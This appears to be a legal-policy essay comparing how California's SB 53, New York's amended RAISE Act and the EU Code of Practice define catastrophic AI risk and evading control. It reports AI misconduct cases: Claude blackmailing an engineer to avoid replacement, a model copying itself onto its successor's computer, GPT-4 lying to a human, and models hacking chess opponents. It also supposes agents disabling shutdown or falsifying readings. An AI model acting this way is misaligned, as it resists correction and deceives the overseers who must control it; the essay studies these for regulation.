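The short list makes the clause easier to use, because a developer's staff can design an experiment around each listed crime without searching a penal code for crimes to test. Both committee analyses describe an experiment that fits one of them, extortion. Anthropic's researchers told a Claude model that they would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model turned to blackmail, a form of extortion, to protect itself. The committee staff offered the experiment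 as evidence about loss of control, not as a reason for choosing the four crimes.

However, the list leaves out some very destructive conduct. Arson and kidnapping are on California's felony lists, so the July draft covered them. The enacted clause covers neither, unless the same conduct also amounts to one of the listed crimes or a cyberattack. It also leaves out bribery, sabotage and killings other than murder.

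The harm threshold already excludes petty offences, so the list is not needed for that. Among incidents that reach the threshold, the list distinguishes by legal category, even though burning a warehouse full of medicines can be just as bad for the public as stealing them.

The enacted clause also omits soliciting and aiding crimes, which SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act included. A chatbot that explains an alarm system to a burglar has not committed theft itself, so its answer no longer falls under the clause. The omission excludes much of the ordinary misuse that the earlier texts covered.

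Murder and theft both depend on what the person intended or knew, but SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act still don't specify what state of mind to assume for the hypothetical human. Cyberattacks partly avoid this problem because they count without any comparison to a human crime. But neither law defines "cyberattack", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model accidentally crashing a hospital network.

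### Cyberattacks directed by a person

SB 1047's cyberattack clause covered both human hackers and unattended agents, but only for attacks on critical infrastructure. The July draft of SB 53 covered any cyberattack that reached the harm threshold, whether the model conducted it or assisted.

In the enacted law, the condition about human involvement comes before both the word "cyberattack" and the list of crimes, so it applies to both. The effect depends on how the hacker works:

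| What the hacker does | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a chatbot for malware and launches it himself | Counts | Appears not to count: the model assisted but did not carry out the attack |
| Directs an agent through the attack, step by step | Counts | Appears not to count: a human intervened throughout |
| Gives an agent a target and goes to bed | Counts | Probably counts: the agent attacked unattended |

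As a result, a criminal who closely supervises his agent creates less of a "catastrophic risk" than one who leaves it alone, even if both black out the same city. It is hard to think of a safety reason for this, since an expert hacker guiding an agent may well do more damage than the agent would by itself.

This reading is open to reasonable objections. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature expresses concern about "malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as an example. The September analysis still contains a passage from July on a model's ability to "write the underlying code for a virus or malware", which is help for a human attacker. A lawyer could also argue that "oversight" and "supervision" mean a check that protects the public, and that a criminal giving orders provides no such check.

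The last argument is the best, and it might bring the hacker who directs an agent step by step back under the clause. But the clause also contains the neutral word "intervention", and it refers to any human, not just a responsible one. None of the arguments gives much reason to cover the hacker who launches the malware himself. Legislators removed the word "assist" after the July draft, and courts usually assume that such deletions are deliberate. The passage about malware is weak evidence, because the staff wrote it for the earlier text and left it almost unchanged.

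So the text and its drafting history suggest that helping a human hacker falls outside the clause, though this is less certain for an agent under close human direction. Such an attack could still fall within "catastrophic risk" if the model also evaded the control of its developer or user (see the next section), but a model that helps a hacker as instructed does not obviously evade anyone's control.

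### Harm by an intervening human

Under the original RAISE Act, harm "inflicted by an intervening human actor" counted against the developer only if it met conditions on causation, foreseeability and prevention. The foreseeability condition required the person's conduct to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

In law, an intervening actor is someone whose act comes between another person's conduct and the harm. If a shop sells a kitchen knife and the buyer stabs someone, the buyer is the intervening actor. The New York rule used this idea to determine when a developer's release of a model was too remote from the crime.

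The rule mattered most for the weapons clause. Suppose a chemist uses a model to design a nerve agent and injures 200 people. The chemist inflicts the harm, so all three conditions apply. The foreseeability condition is demanding if "probable" is read literally. A developer may foresee that someone could try to make a nerve agent, but is unlikely to regard that as the probable result of releasing a chatbot. Courts often use "foreseeable" and "probable" more loosely, and they might have done so here, since the literal reading would have left the weapons clause with little effect.

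The developer could not rely on the rule in the typical case of autonomous conduct, because no human inflicts the harm when an unattended agent begins to steal without being asked. The only causal test was whether the developer's use, storage or release of the model had "caused or materially enabled" the loss. New York's first version therefore made misuse of weapons harder to attribute to the developer than a model's own crimes, even though it described the misuse more plainly.

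The rule and the autonomous-conduct clause could both apply to some cases. If a fraudster tells an agent to empty pensioners' accounts and leaves it to work alone, the fraudster comes between the developer's release of the model and the theft, but the agent does the stealing with no meaningful human intervention. The developer could argue that the fraudster inflicted the harm, the state could argue that the agent did, and the text does not settle the question. The rule applied more clearly where a model had aided a crime that a person then carried out.

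The amended RAISE Act contains no such rule in its catastrophe definition. A developer's work with the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, whoever inflicts it, so the chemist's attack no longer has to be a probable consequence of the release. The developer may still argue in a dispute that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. The original Act also preserved that argument, in addition to the special rule.

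### An agent steals $1.2 billion

Suppose a payments company uses an agent built on a frontier model to run its customers' accounts. One night, without being asked, the agent forges authorisations and moves $1.2 billion into accounts it has opened. No employee looks at the transfers until morning. The forgeries suggest a purpose, so the conduct would be theft on either reading of the hypothetical human's state of mind.

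The table applies each text to this theft and to some variations of it. "Yes" means the event fits the description of a critical harm or, under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, of an incident covered by the definition of catastrophic risk. Those two laws also require the risk of such an incident to be foreseeable and material.

| Case | SB 1047 (final) | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted and amended RAISE Act |
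|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent steals $1.2 billion unattended | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It steals $700 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| A person approves each transfer | Yes if she barely looks, otherwise doubtful | Only if her approval is not meaningful | Yes if she barely looks, otherwise doubtful | Only if her approval is not meaningful |
| An agent burns down $1.2 billion of property | Yes | Yes | Yes, as arson | No, unless it is a cyberattack |
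| An agent's gross negligence kills 150 people | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No in California, arguable in New York |

All the texts cover the original theft. A developer's best defence would be to dispute the loss. If the company's bank froze the new accounts in the morning and returned every dollar, it is debatable whether anybody suffered $1.2 billion of damage. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act include "loss of" tangible or intangible property, which covers a bank balance, but neither specifies how long the owner must be without it.

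A theft of $700 million would meet only SB 1047's threshold, which was $500 million. If news of the theft cut the payments company's market value by $3 billion, only the stolen money would count under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, because both exclude losses in the value of equity. Under the July draft, a second $700 million theft a week later would have counted as part of the same scheme, bringing the total to $1.4 billion. Under the enacted law, it would probably be a separate incident, and neither theft would reach the threshold.

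If a person approves each transfer, whether the clause applies depends on how carefully she reviews them. If she clicks "yes" four hundred times an hour, her involvement is limited and probably not meaningful, so every version of the clause could apply. If she examines each transfer and understands that the money belongs to somebody else, she is using the agent to steal. The autonomous-conduct clause then probably doesn't cover the case in any version, and SB 53 has no other clause for theft.

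Suppose an agent that manages a warehouse complex overrides the safety limits on the heaters, apparently on purpose, until the buildings burn. This would be arson if a human did it. Arson is in both states' penal laws and on California's felony lists, but it is not one of the four crimes in the enacted clause. To apply the clause, the state would have to call the fire a cyberattack, which would be hard to argue if the agent used controls that its operator had given it.

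The gap is even odder with digital money. Suppose the payments agent deletes the only keys to the $1.2 billion instead of stealing it, so that no one can ever spend it. The customers lose as much as they would have in the theft. But the agent has taken nothing, so this is probably not theft, and the enacted clause again applies only if deleting the keys is a cyberattack.

In the last case, an unattended agent that dispatches trains overlooks repeated reports of a faulty signal, and 150 passengers die in a collision. An equally careless human dispatcher could be guilty of involuntary manslaughter in California or criminally negligent homicide in New York, so SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have applied. It is unclear whether the July draft would have. California's felony lists do not name involuntary manslaughter, but they include any felony in which the offender personally inflicts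 great bodily injury, and lawyers could argue about whether a dispatcher does that.

SB 53 as enacted does not cover the collision. In California, a human dispatcher's gross negligence would not be murder unless the dispatcher knew of the danger to life and consciously ignored it, and negligence is not enough for assault. New York's assault law is broader. It covers injuring somebody through criminal negligence with a "dangerous instrument", which can include a vehicle. A New York lawyer could therefore argue that the collision would be assault if a human had dispatched the train, and that the amended RAISE Act covers it even though the identical words in SB 53 do not.

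## What does "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" mean?

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act list evasion of control beside weapons and unattended crimes, but neither law defines "evading", "control" or "user".

### An earlier version in a federal order

A similar phrase appears in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. Companies developing such models had to tell the federal government about their training and safety tests.

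The order's examples of these tasks included making it much easier for non-experts to obtain or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". CNAS (2023), a security think tank in Washington, annotated the definition within days and called them all potential national security risks.

This wording was wider than SB 53's in that it included evasion of "oversight", so a model that hid its actions from a monitor would have qualified even if it obeyed every command. It was narrower in that the evasion had to involve deception or obfuscation, while SB 53 also covers a model that openly locks its operators out. The word "permitting" left it unclear whether the one evading control would be the model itself or a person using it to get around someone else's supervision. Under SB 53, the model must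 be the one evading control, because the clause concerns an incident involving "a frontier model doing" one of the listed things.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, so its definition has no legal force. A new order in 2026 creates a category of "covered frontier models" but relies on voluntary oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It is unclear whether the state drafters took their phrase from Biden's order. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report of Newsom's working group as the texts that inspired SB 53.

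### From something to test for to a kind of catastrophe

The original RAISE Act used nearly the same words as SB 53 for a different purpose. It required a developer to describe how it tested whether its model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. AGORA's copy of the Act lists this possibility alongside misuse, modification, extra computing power and use of the model to create another frontier model.

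Evasion could therefore lead to a catastrophe, but the catastrophe itself still had to involve a CBRN weapon or a crime. If a model had escaped and killed 200 people without doing anything that would be a crime if a human did it, it would not have caused a critical harm.

Wiener's July 2025 draft of SB 53 listed evasion among its "dangerous capabilities". The draft defined these as capacities so, read literally, it required that a model be able to evade control, even if it didn't do so during the incident. The enacted law requires the model to evade control in the incident.

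This change partly answers an objection from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in July, the association called evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk. It feared that companies might be investigated over "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". But SB 53 still defines a risk, so developers have to estimate what a model might do.

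New York copied the enacted clause in 2026, adding evasion, which was not one of the categories in its earlier definition. The law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), is therefore not quite right to describe the new definition as relying on "the same general categories of model conduct" as the old one.

### What counts as evading

Evading something means escaping it, usually by some trick or effort. A taxpayer who pays too little because she added up her receipts wrongly has not evaded tax. Likewise, a model that misunderstands an order, or crashes and stops responding, has not evaded anybody's control. A model does evade control if it moves its work to another server after receiving notice that it is about to be switched off.

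This meaning again raises the question of a model's purpose, which SB 1047's drafters had tried to avoid by imagining a human in the model's place. An agent that is clearing disk space might delete the program that its operator uses to pause it. The deletion looks like an accident if the agent also deleted a thousand other files of the same size, but like evasion if it deleted only that program, just after the operator announced a pause. Developers can make this judgement from records of what the model did and when, without deciding whether software has intentions.

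The committee's staff gave several examples of AI systems that had caused concern about loss of control, and most of them would not meet the wording of the clause:

- A system that Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, was training on a boat-racing game learned to score points by circling in a harbour and crashing into other boats. It was misaligned, but nothing in the staff's account suggests that he couldn't switch it off.
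- GPT-4, in a test, tried to hire a person online to solve a puzzle that a website used to keep bots out, and claimed to be a human with poor eyesight. It was evading the website's control, and the website was neither its developer nor its user.
- Models that were losing at chess sometimes tried to hack the opposing program. This was cheating, but it did not stop anyone from directing the models.
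- A model that was due to be replaced inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. This fits the clause well, because the model acted to defeat its developer's decision.

The blackmail experiment with Claude is harder to classify. The model did not escape or disable anything, but if the threat had worked, the engineer could no longer have freely decided whether to replace it. The staff later described the case more carefully. In July they wrote that the model "blackmailed" the engineer, and in September that it "indicated an intent" to do so.

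### What control is, and whose control matters

It makes sense to read control as the power to direct, correct or stop the model, which is close to the EU Code's definition of loss of control. If control meant that a model followed every instruction, nearly all deliberate disobedience would be evasion. An agent that books a more expensive hotel than its user asked for has disobeyed her, but she can still cancel the booking and close the account.

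Hiding from a monitor is harder to classify, but the better reading is that it counts as evading control when it takes away a person's chance to intervene. A developer could argue that escaping notice is different from evading control, because SB 53 refers elsewhere to a model that subverts a developer's "controls or monitoring" and to one that circumvents "oversight mechanisms", and legislators used different words for different things. But people often need to know what a model is doing before they can stop it. For example, an agent at a water plant might falsify its readings so that the operator doesn't reduce the chlorine. The operator could close the valve at any time, but the false readings give him no reason to.

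The phrase "developer or user" raises another problem, because the two may want different things. The plain meaning of "or" is that evading either party's control is enough. The table applies this reading to cases where the harm is large enough to count.

| What happens | Whose control fails | Does the evasion clause apply? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent blocks its user's stop command, though its developer could still cut it off | The user's | Yes |
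| An agent copies itself to a server that nobody knows about | Both | Yes |
| On a user's orders, an agent disables its developer's monitoring so that the developer can't stop it | The developer's | Probably |
| A user words his requests cleverly so that a model gives help it should refuse | The developer's | Probably not: the user got around the safeguards |
| A thief copies a model's weights and runs it himself | The developer's | No: the model did nothing to escape |
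| An agent openly refuses a user's order because its developer's rules forbid it | Arguably the user's | Probably not: an open refusal is not evasion |

The third case matters when a hacker directs his agent step by step. His attack appears to fall outside the autonomous-conduct clause, but it may fall within the evasion clause if he first has the agent switch off its developer's monitoring. The evasion clause does not require the model to act against the wishes of both its developer and its user, so a model that obeys its user can still evade its developer's control.

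The difference between this case and the fourth is small, since in both a criminal gets past the developer's safeguards. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection distinguished misuse from evasion by the model when it referred to risks that arise from "misuse or model evasion". That distinction would disappear if every successful trick by a user counted as evasion, even though one could say that a model talked out of its refusals has escaped its developer's control.

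*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online forum post explaining the law, summarises the clause as "loss of control". This shorthand is natural but inexact, because a company that loses the only password to its own system has lost control of the model without the model evading anything. A model may also evade its user while remaining under its developer's control.

### Open weights and removed safeguards

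Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. A developer that does this cannot recall the copies or shut them down, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in July. The developer could argue that a downloaded copy is no longer under its control and so cannot evade that control.

But the clause also mentions the user. A factory that runs a downloaded model on its own computers is a user, and if the model copies itself elsewhere to avoid being switched off, it evades the factory's control. The developer is connected to the harm because it published the weights. SB 53's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying", and deployment is one of the activities that can materially contribute to a catastrophe.

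SB 53 contains no exclusion that would let a developer disclaim responsibility for a model because a stranger has since retrained it. Trade associations asked for one in September 2025, to cover models that unaffiliated parties have "substantially modified". In New York, Governor Hochul's approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), takes a middle position. A developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated party has modified may describe the limits of what it knows. This assumes that incidents with modified models can be reportable.

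The clause has a gap when someone deliberately gives up control of a model. If a man downloads an open model, tells it to keep running whatever anyone says, himself included, and puts it on the internet, the model arguably evades neither its developer's control nor its user's, even though nobody can stop it. The developer gave up control when it published the weights, and the user gave up his on purpose. Biden's order would have dealt with this case more easily, at least where the model used deception, because the order referred to "human control" in general.

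NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that studied open models, notes that a model met the order's definition even if its developer had added technical safeguards against dangerous use. Paul Scharre of CNAS explained that people can often remove such safeguards with a few hundred dollars of extra training.

SB 53 has no similar sentence, but the word "foreseeable" has some of the same effect, because a developer that publishes weights can expect someone to remove the safeguards. Which clause applies depends on the safeguard removed. If a user removes a model's refusals and it helps him make a nerve agent, the weapons clause applies. If he removes the training that made it accept being switched off, and it later locks him out, the evasion clause applies.

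### Mass harm that is not a listed crime

Unlike the autonomous-conduct clause, the evasion clause requires neither a lack of human oversight nor a listed crime. It can therefore cover a model that engineers are watching but cannot stop, and conduct that would be legal for a human.

SB 53 may cover the hospital chain's model that bought up nearly all of a scarce drug, depending on how the model resisted. If the staff cancelled its purchasing account and it opened another, it evaded their control. If they only typed "stop" and it kept buying, the case is weaker, because they could still have stopped it by cancelling the account.

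The evasion clause may also cover the agent that burned down a warehouse complex, though the autonomous-conduct clause probably does not. The operator used the heaters' safety limits to restrain the agent, so by deliberately defeating them it arguably evaded his control. The evasion clause does not cover the agent that dispatched trains carelessly, because it did not evade anyone's control.

Developers will object to the warehouse example because, if every safety limit is a form of control, almost any crime that an agent commits unprompted will involve some evasion, and it is hard to see why legislators listed four crimes. That is a good reason not to treat every broken rule as evasion, but it is less persuasive where the agent disabled a working safeguard. Even if that counts as evasion, the list would still matter for agents that steal because a criminal told them to, or that commit crimes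 with powers their operators freely gave them.

### What limits the clause

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, as under SB 1047, an escape alone is not a catastrophe, because the harm must exceed the threshold. But the definition concerns a *risk* of such harm, so a developer that sees its model escape in a test has to consider what the model might do next.

The harm must also arise from a single incident, which may be easier to show here than under the autonomous-conduct clause. Ten thousand thefts by an unattended agent look like ten thousand incidents. But if the agent first escaped from its operator and then committed the thefts, the state could argue that the escape was the single incident and that all the losses arose from it. A developer would again point to the deleted words "scheme, or course of conduct". The state's argument is still fairly strong, at least for harm that follows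 soon after the escape, but it weakens if the agent commits the thefts over several years.

The law does not specify how closely the evasion must be connected to the harm. The incident only has to "involve" a model evading control. For example, a hospital's model might hide a log file from the IT department on the same day it mislabels a drug, killing 60 patients. If hiding the file made no difference to the deaths, it would be strange to classify them as a catastrophe involving evasion, and a court would probably require some causal link.

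The developer's work must also "materially contribute" to the harm. This is usually easy to show when a model escapes, since the developer built it. It is harder to show if a user retrained the model to resist shutdown and gave it access to dangerous equipment, because the user then did much of what made the disaster possible.

Finally, the risk must be foreseeable and material. The experiments the committee described make it hard to argue that no developer could foresee evasion, but they do not show how likely a particular model is to evade control and cause harm on this scale.

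### Could legislators define evasion precisely?

Research on loss of control offers some possible definitions. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, classifies loss of control as a kind of malfunction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection paraphrased it as models that "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". This definition is easy to apply after an accident, because investigators can find out whether anybody was in charge. But it is much broader than evasion, since it would also cover the careless train dispatcher.

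The report's definition is stricter than this paraphrase. It describes AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain control. This fits the worst case well, but developers can't safely test for it, and it would exclude a model that killed 60 people before an engineer managed to switch it off.

Apollo Research has proposed grading loss of control by severity and persistence. This would suit a statute better than a yes-or-no definition. The harm threshold already measures severity, and investigators could measure persistence as the time from the first attempt to stop a model until it stopped. Legislators would still have to decide how long was too long, and the limit would depend on the model's use, since an hour without control is more dangerous when the model runs a power station than when it is a travel agent's chatbot.

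The committee's amendments in SB 53's July draft would have required developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they owned and controlled. This idea is more practical because a company can test that ability with a drill. But the drill tests the company's equipment, and a model that doesn't resist shutdown in a drill may still resist it in a real emergency.

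A drafter could combine these ideas by describing acts. A model would evade control if, without permission from the person whose control was at stake, it:

- disabled or delayed a means of stopping it;
- copied itself to, or ran itself in, a place that the person couldn't reach;
- prevented the person from changing or replacing it;
- falsified information that the person relied on to decide whether to intervene.

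Developers could test for each of these. For example, engineers could give a long task to an agent with a working off switch, tell it halfway through that they were about to switch it off, and count how often it interfered with the switch. Biden's order would instead have required them to judge whether the agent was being deceptive, which is possible but leaves more room for dispute.

A model may behave differently in such tests if it recognises them, and the results depend heavily on how the engineers set them up. Even with a reliable result, such as interference in 3% of trials, a developer would not know how likely the model was to kill more than 50 people. A precise definition of evasion would help in identifying it, but would not help much in deciding whether the risk was "material".

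### The case for precise wording

The Chamber of Progress objected that, without "clear technical criteria", evasion created "significant uncertainty" for companies. Developers have to assess this risk, so it is reasonable for them to want to know what it includes. One company might test only whether its model can copy its own weights, while another also tests whether its model lies to its supervisors, and both could claim to have followed the law.

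The lack of notice is a smaller problem than the Chamber suggests. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for people to know what it requires, but they are more lenient with civil rules for businesses than with criminal laws. SB 53 doesn't ban models that might evade control, and each large developer sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The rule against false or misleading statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company unsure whether something counts as evasion can include it in its framework, which usually takes some extra testing and a few more paragraphs.

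A better argument for precision is that vague wording is hard to enforce and may protect the developers that take the clause least seriously. If a developer defines evasion so narrowly that its tests never find any, the state will struggle to prove that the definition is wrong, and the good-faith exemption makes this even harder.

Large developers have to publish their frameworks, so researchers and journalists can compare them and criticise a company whose definition is unusually narrow. This helps somewhat, but it does not penalise the company. The July amendments would have done more to make companies be precise where the statute was not. From 2030, independent auditors would have had to report any part of a developer's safety protocol that was not "stated clearly enough" to determine whether the developer had complied. Legislators removed the audits in September.

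### The case for open wording

The best reason to keep the wording open is that nobody knows all the ways a model might evade control. Before the GPT-4 test, a drafter would probably not have thought of a model hiring a person to get past a security check. The evidence is also new. In July, SB 53's findings referred to "growing evidence" of catastrophic risks, including loss of control, but the enacted version says only that "there is concern". Legislators this unsure about the danger had little basis for a complete list of its forms.

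Legislators can update a list, but they would be slow to do so because SB 53's yearly review would not prompt the legislature to act on this definition. Models would probably have changed several times before a new list took effect.

A list also encourages developers to focus on the behaviors it names. If the law named only the copying of weights, a company could train its model never to copy its weights and report a low risk of evasion, even though the model would still falsify its logs. The company could do this without intending to mislead anyone, because companies naturally spend their testing budgets on what the law mentions.

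Open wording doesn't prevent this, however, because SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds, so a company can still write an easy test. A fixed list would at least set a minimum that every developer had to meet and let the public compare their results.

Legislators can avoid much of this choice by keeping the general words and adding examples that always count. The law could provide that evasion "includes, without limitation," disabling a shutdown mechanism or making unauthorised copies. Developers would know the minimum that counts as evasion, and the state could still act on conduct nobody had predicted. The phrase "without limitation" would matter because courts sometimes read general words as covering only things that resemble the examples beside them. Hard cases would remain uncertain, including the blackmail experiment and the user who deliberately sets a model loose. But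 the examples would settle the easy cases, which SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act now leave to each developer's judgement.

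## How does the EU Code of Practice define loss of control?

The EU Code of Practice describes loss of control in two sentences and lists several things that might cause it, while SB 53 leaves "evading" and "control" undefined. The Code builds on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the Act, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues reprint in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes businesses that build products on the model.

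The condition about the EU market could matter a great deal if a model escapes. Suppose a model escapes from a company's computers in Texas and wrecks Chile's payment system. The company could argue that this had little effect on the EU market. But the definition concerns a risk, so if the company sells the same model in Europe, the Commission could reply that the same thing might happen there.

The definition doesn't mention control, which appears instead in recital 110, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act. These passages guide interpretation but impose no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in the same phrase as intentional misuse. It also mentions CBRN risks, which might arise through lower "barriers to entry" in the copy that the Future of Life Institute publishes, and models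 that copy themselves or train other models.

### The weapons and loss-of-control entries

Appendix 1.4 of the Code's safety chapter lists the four specified risks. It describes loss of control as risks "from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model," and the weapons risk as risks "from enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents." Each entry has a second sentence about how the danger might arise.

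| | CBRN | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Malicious actors", or anyone who causes an accident | "Humans", who lose an ability; the first sentence mentions nobody who takes it from them |
| Act | "Enabling" an attack or accident | "Losing the ability" to direct, modify or shut down |
| Object | "Related weapons or materials" | "A model" |
| Mechanism | Lower barriers to entry or greater impact, at any of six stages from design to use | Eight possible causes, including deception, self-replication and "power-seeking behaviour" |
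| Threshold | The model must "significantly" lower the barriers or increase the impact | Control must no longer be reliable; no amount of harm |

Unlike the weapons entry, which mainly concerns people who use a model to do harm, the loss-of-control entry does not require any particular conduct. It therefore avoids the question of purpose that the word "evading" raises in SB 53. Suppose an agent that manages a data centre changes so many settings so quickly that the engineers can't work out how to stop it. This is probably not evasion, because the agent never tried to keep them from stopping it, but it fits the first sentence of the EU entry.

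The word "humans" also covers a case that the American clause may miss. If someone deliberately sets an open model loose, humans have lost the ability to shut it down, even though that person intended it. The word fits theft less well, because a thief who runs a stolen copy can still switch it off, so the developer has lost control but humans in general have not. This matters little, since the Code deals with stolen models separately.

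The "or" in "direct, modify, or shut down" suggests that losing any one of these abilities counts as loss of control. This is sensible because a company whose model handles the accounts of thousands of businesses may hesitate for days before shutting it down, so it also needs to be able to correct the model while it is running.

"Reliably" is harder to interpret. Every chatbot sometimes ignores an instruction, so on a strict reading nobody can reliably direct any of them. The Act's definition excludes trivial cases, since a chatbot that writes a long email when asked for a short one has no significant impact on the EU market. But the Code doesn't specify how often a stop command must work. A 97% success rate may be enough for a travel assistant but far too low for a model that controls a power station.

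The entry also describes a situation rather than a harm. A model that copies itself to a rented server and then does nothing may already be beyond human control. But under the Code, signatories should, in case of doubt, interpret the appendix in light of the probability and severity of harm, so they have to consider what the model might do next, much as a developer must under SB 53.

### Capabilities and propensities

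An engineer could not design many tests from the first sentence of the loss-of-control entry alone, but Appendix 1.3 helps by listing "sources" of systemic risk. These are 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies to behave in a certain way) and 13 affordances and other circumstances, such as a model's access to tools.

Suppose a bank uses a model to maintain its software. The danger depends partly on whether the model can copy itself to another computer, which is a capability, but also on whether it tends to resist changes to its goals and whether the bank has given it passwords for outside servers. A model that would escape but lacks the means poses a different problem from one that could escape easily but never tries.

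Many of the causes in the loss-of-control entry have a counterpart in these lists that engineers can test experimentally. The tests in the last column are illustrative, and the Code does not require them.

| Cause in the entry | Related source in Appendix 1.3 | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Capability to self-replicate | Give the model access to a spare server and see whether it can set up a working copy |
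| Deception | Capabilities to deceive and to evade human oversight | Compare its answers when it believes that nobody is checking them |
| Resistance to goal modification | Propensity for "harmful resistance to goal modification" | Announce that engineers will retrain it and count how often it interferes |
| Creating or improving AI models | Capability to automate AI research and development | Set it a research task and compare its work with a specialist's |

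The list of propensities includes "lawlessness", which the Code describes as acting without reasonable regard to legal duties that "similarly situated persons" would have. This is the Code's closest equivalent to the American autonomous-conduct clause, and both rely on a comparison with a hypothetical human. But the Code treats lawlessness as a warning sign that may contribute to a risk, so nobody needs to decide whether a particular act would be theft or only a breach of contract.

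In Appendix 1.3 of the Code, the level of human oversight is one of many circumstances that may raise or lower the danger, so a provider can't stop its assessment just because someone is overseeing the model. Under SB 53, by contrast, meaningful human oversight takes a model's conduct out of the autonomous-conduct clause.

The Code's glossary defines some of the terms, including deception, which means behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This covers a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly. The glossary doesn't define "misalignment" or "power-seeking", and "human intent" could mean the intent of the developer or of the user. These differ when a model refuses to write malware for a user, as its developer wanted. It would be strange to treat that refusal as a step towards loss of control, so a provider should normally read "human intent" together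 with the limits it has set on the model's use.

### The drafts

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, had a section on the types of systemic risk, and the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) invited comments on it. That draft treated the automation of AI research as a separate risk from loss of control. The final Code instead lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as one possible cause of loss of control. This makes sense if the worry is that a model will build successors that nobody supervises, but it fits less well if people remain in charge and research moves too fast for them to check.

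A second draft followed in December 2024. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs revised it after reviewing stakeholders' feedback. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, contained 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, compared with 10 in the final safety chapter. It had no numerical performance targets, and the chairs warned against expecting any in the final version.

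The four specified risks had probably taken shape by then. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote a sample safety framework based mainly on the third draft, and its summary lists cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It is unclear which companies or campaigners, if any, influenced the wording on loss of control.

### What a provider has to do about the risk

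Loss of control is one of the four specified risks, so a signatory can't skip it by arguing that its model is harmless. The signatory first writes scenarios that describe how loss of control might happen. For the bank's model, a scenario might start with an engineer announcing a replacement and end with a copy of the old model running on a server in another country. The signatory then gathers outside information, such as research and records of past incidents, and tests the model.

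Samwald and colleagues set fairly detailed standards for the tests. Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities and minimise the risk that it hides them. They need access to a version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. The main exceptions are when the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or when the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

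The provider next estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, either in numbers or as a rating such as "moderate" or "critical". It compares the result with acceptance criteria it has written itself. For loss of control, these must include measurable "tiers" based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. One tier might be the model's ability to copy itself to an outside server without help. The provider must also add a safety margin and forecast when its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached.

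If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must stop developing, selling or using the model until it has made the risk acceptable. It may have to restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again. CSET notes that the provider must repeat this process until every identified risk is acceptable.

The safeguards include filtering training data, monitoring what the model writes and releasing it in stages. The security rules treat a model as a possible insider threat, in the same category as a disgruntled employee. They require measures such as sandboxes (closed environments where a program can't reach other systems) to stop the model from copying out its own weights. These security duties end once a provider publishes the weights for anyone to download. Theft is then no longer a concern, but the model can't be contained in secure storage either.

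By the time of release, the provider must give the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its scores. The provider normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

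Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the incident is enough to start them.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including weights leaving their secure storage | 5 days |
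| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

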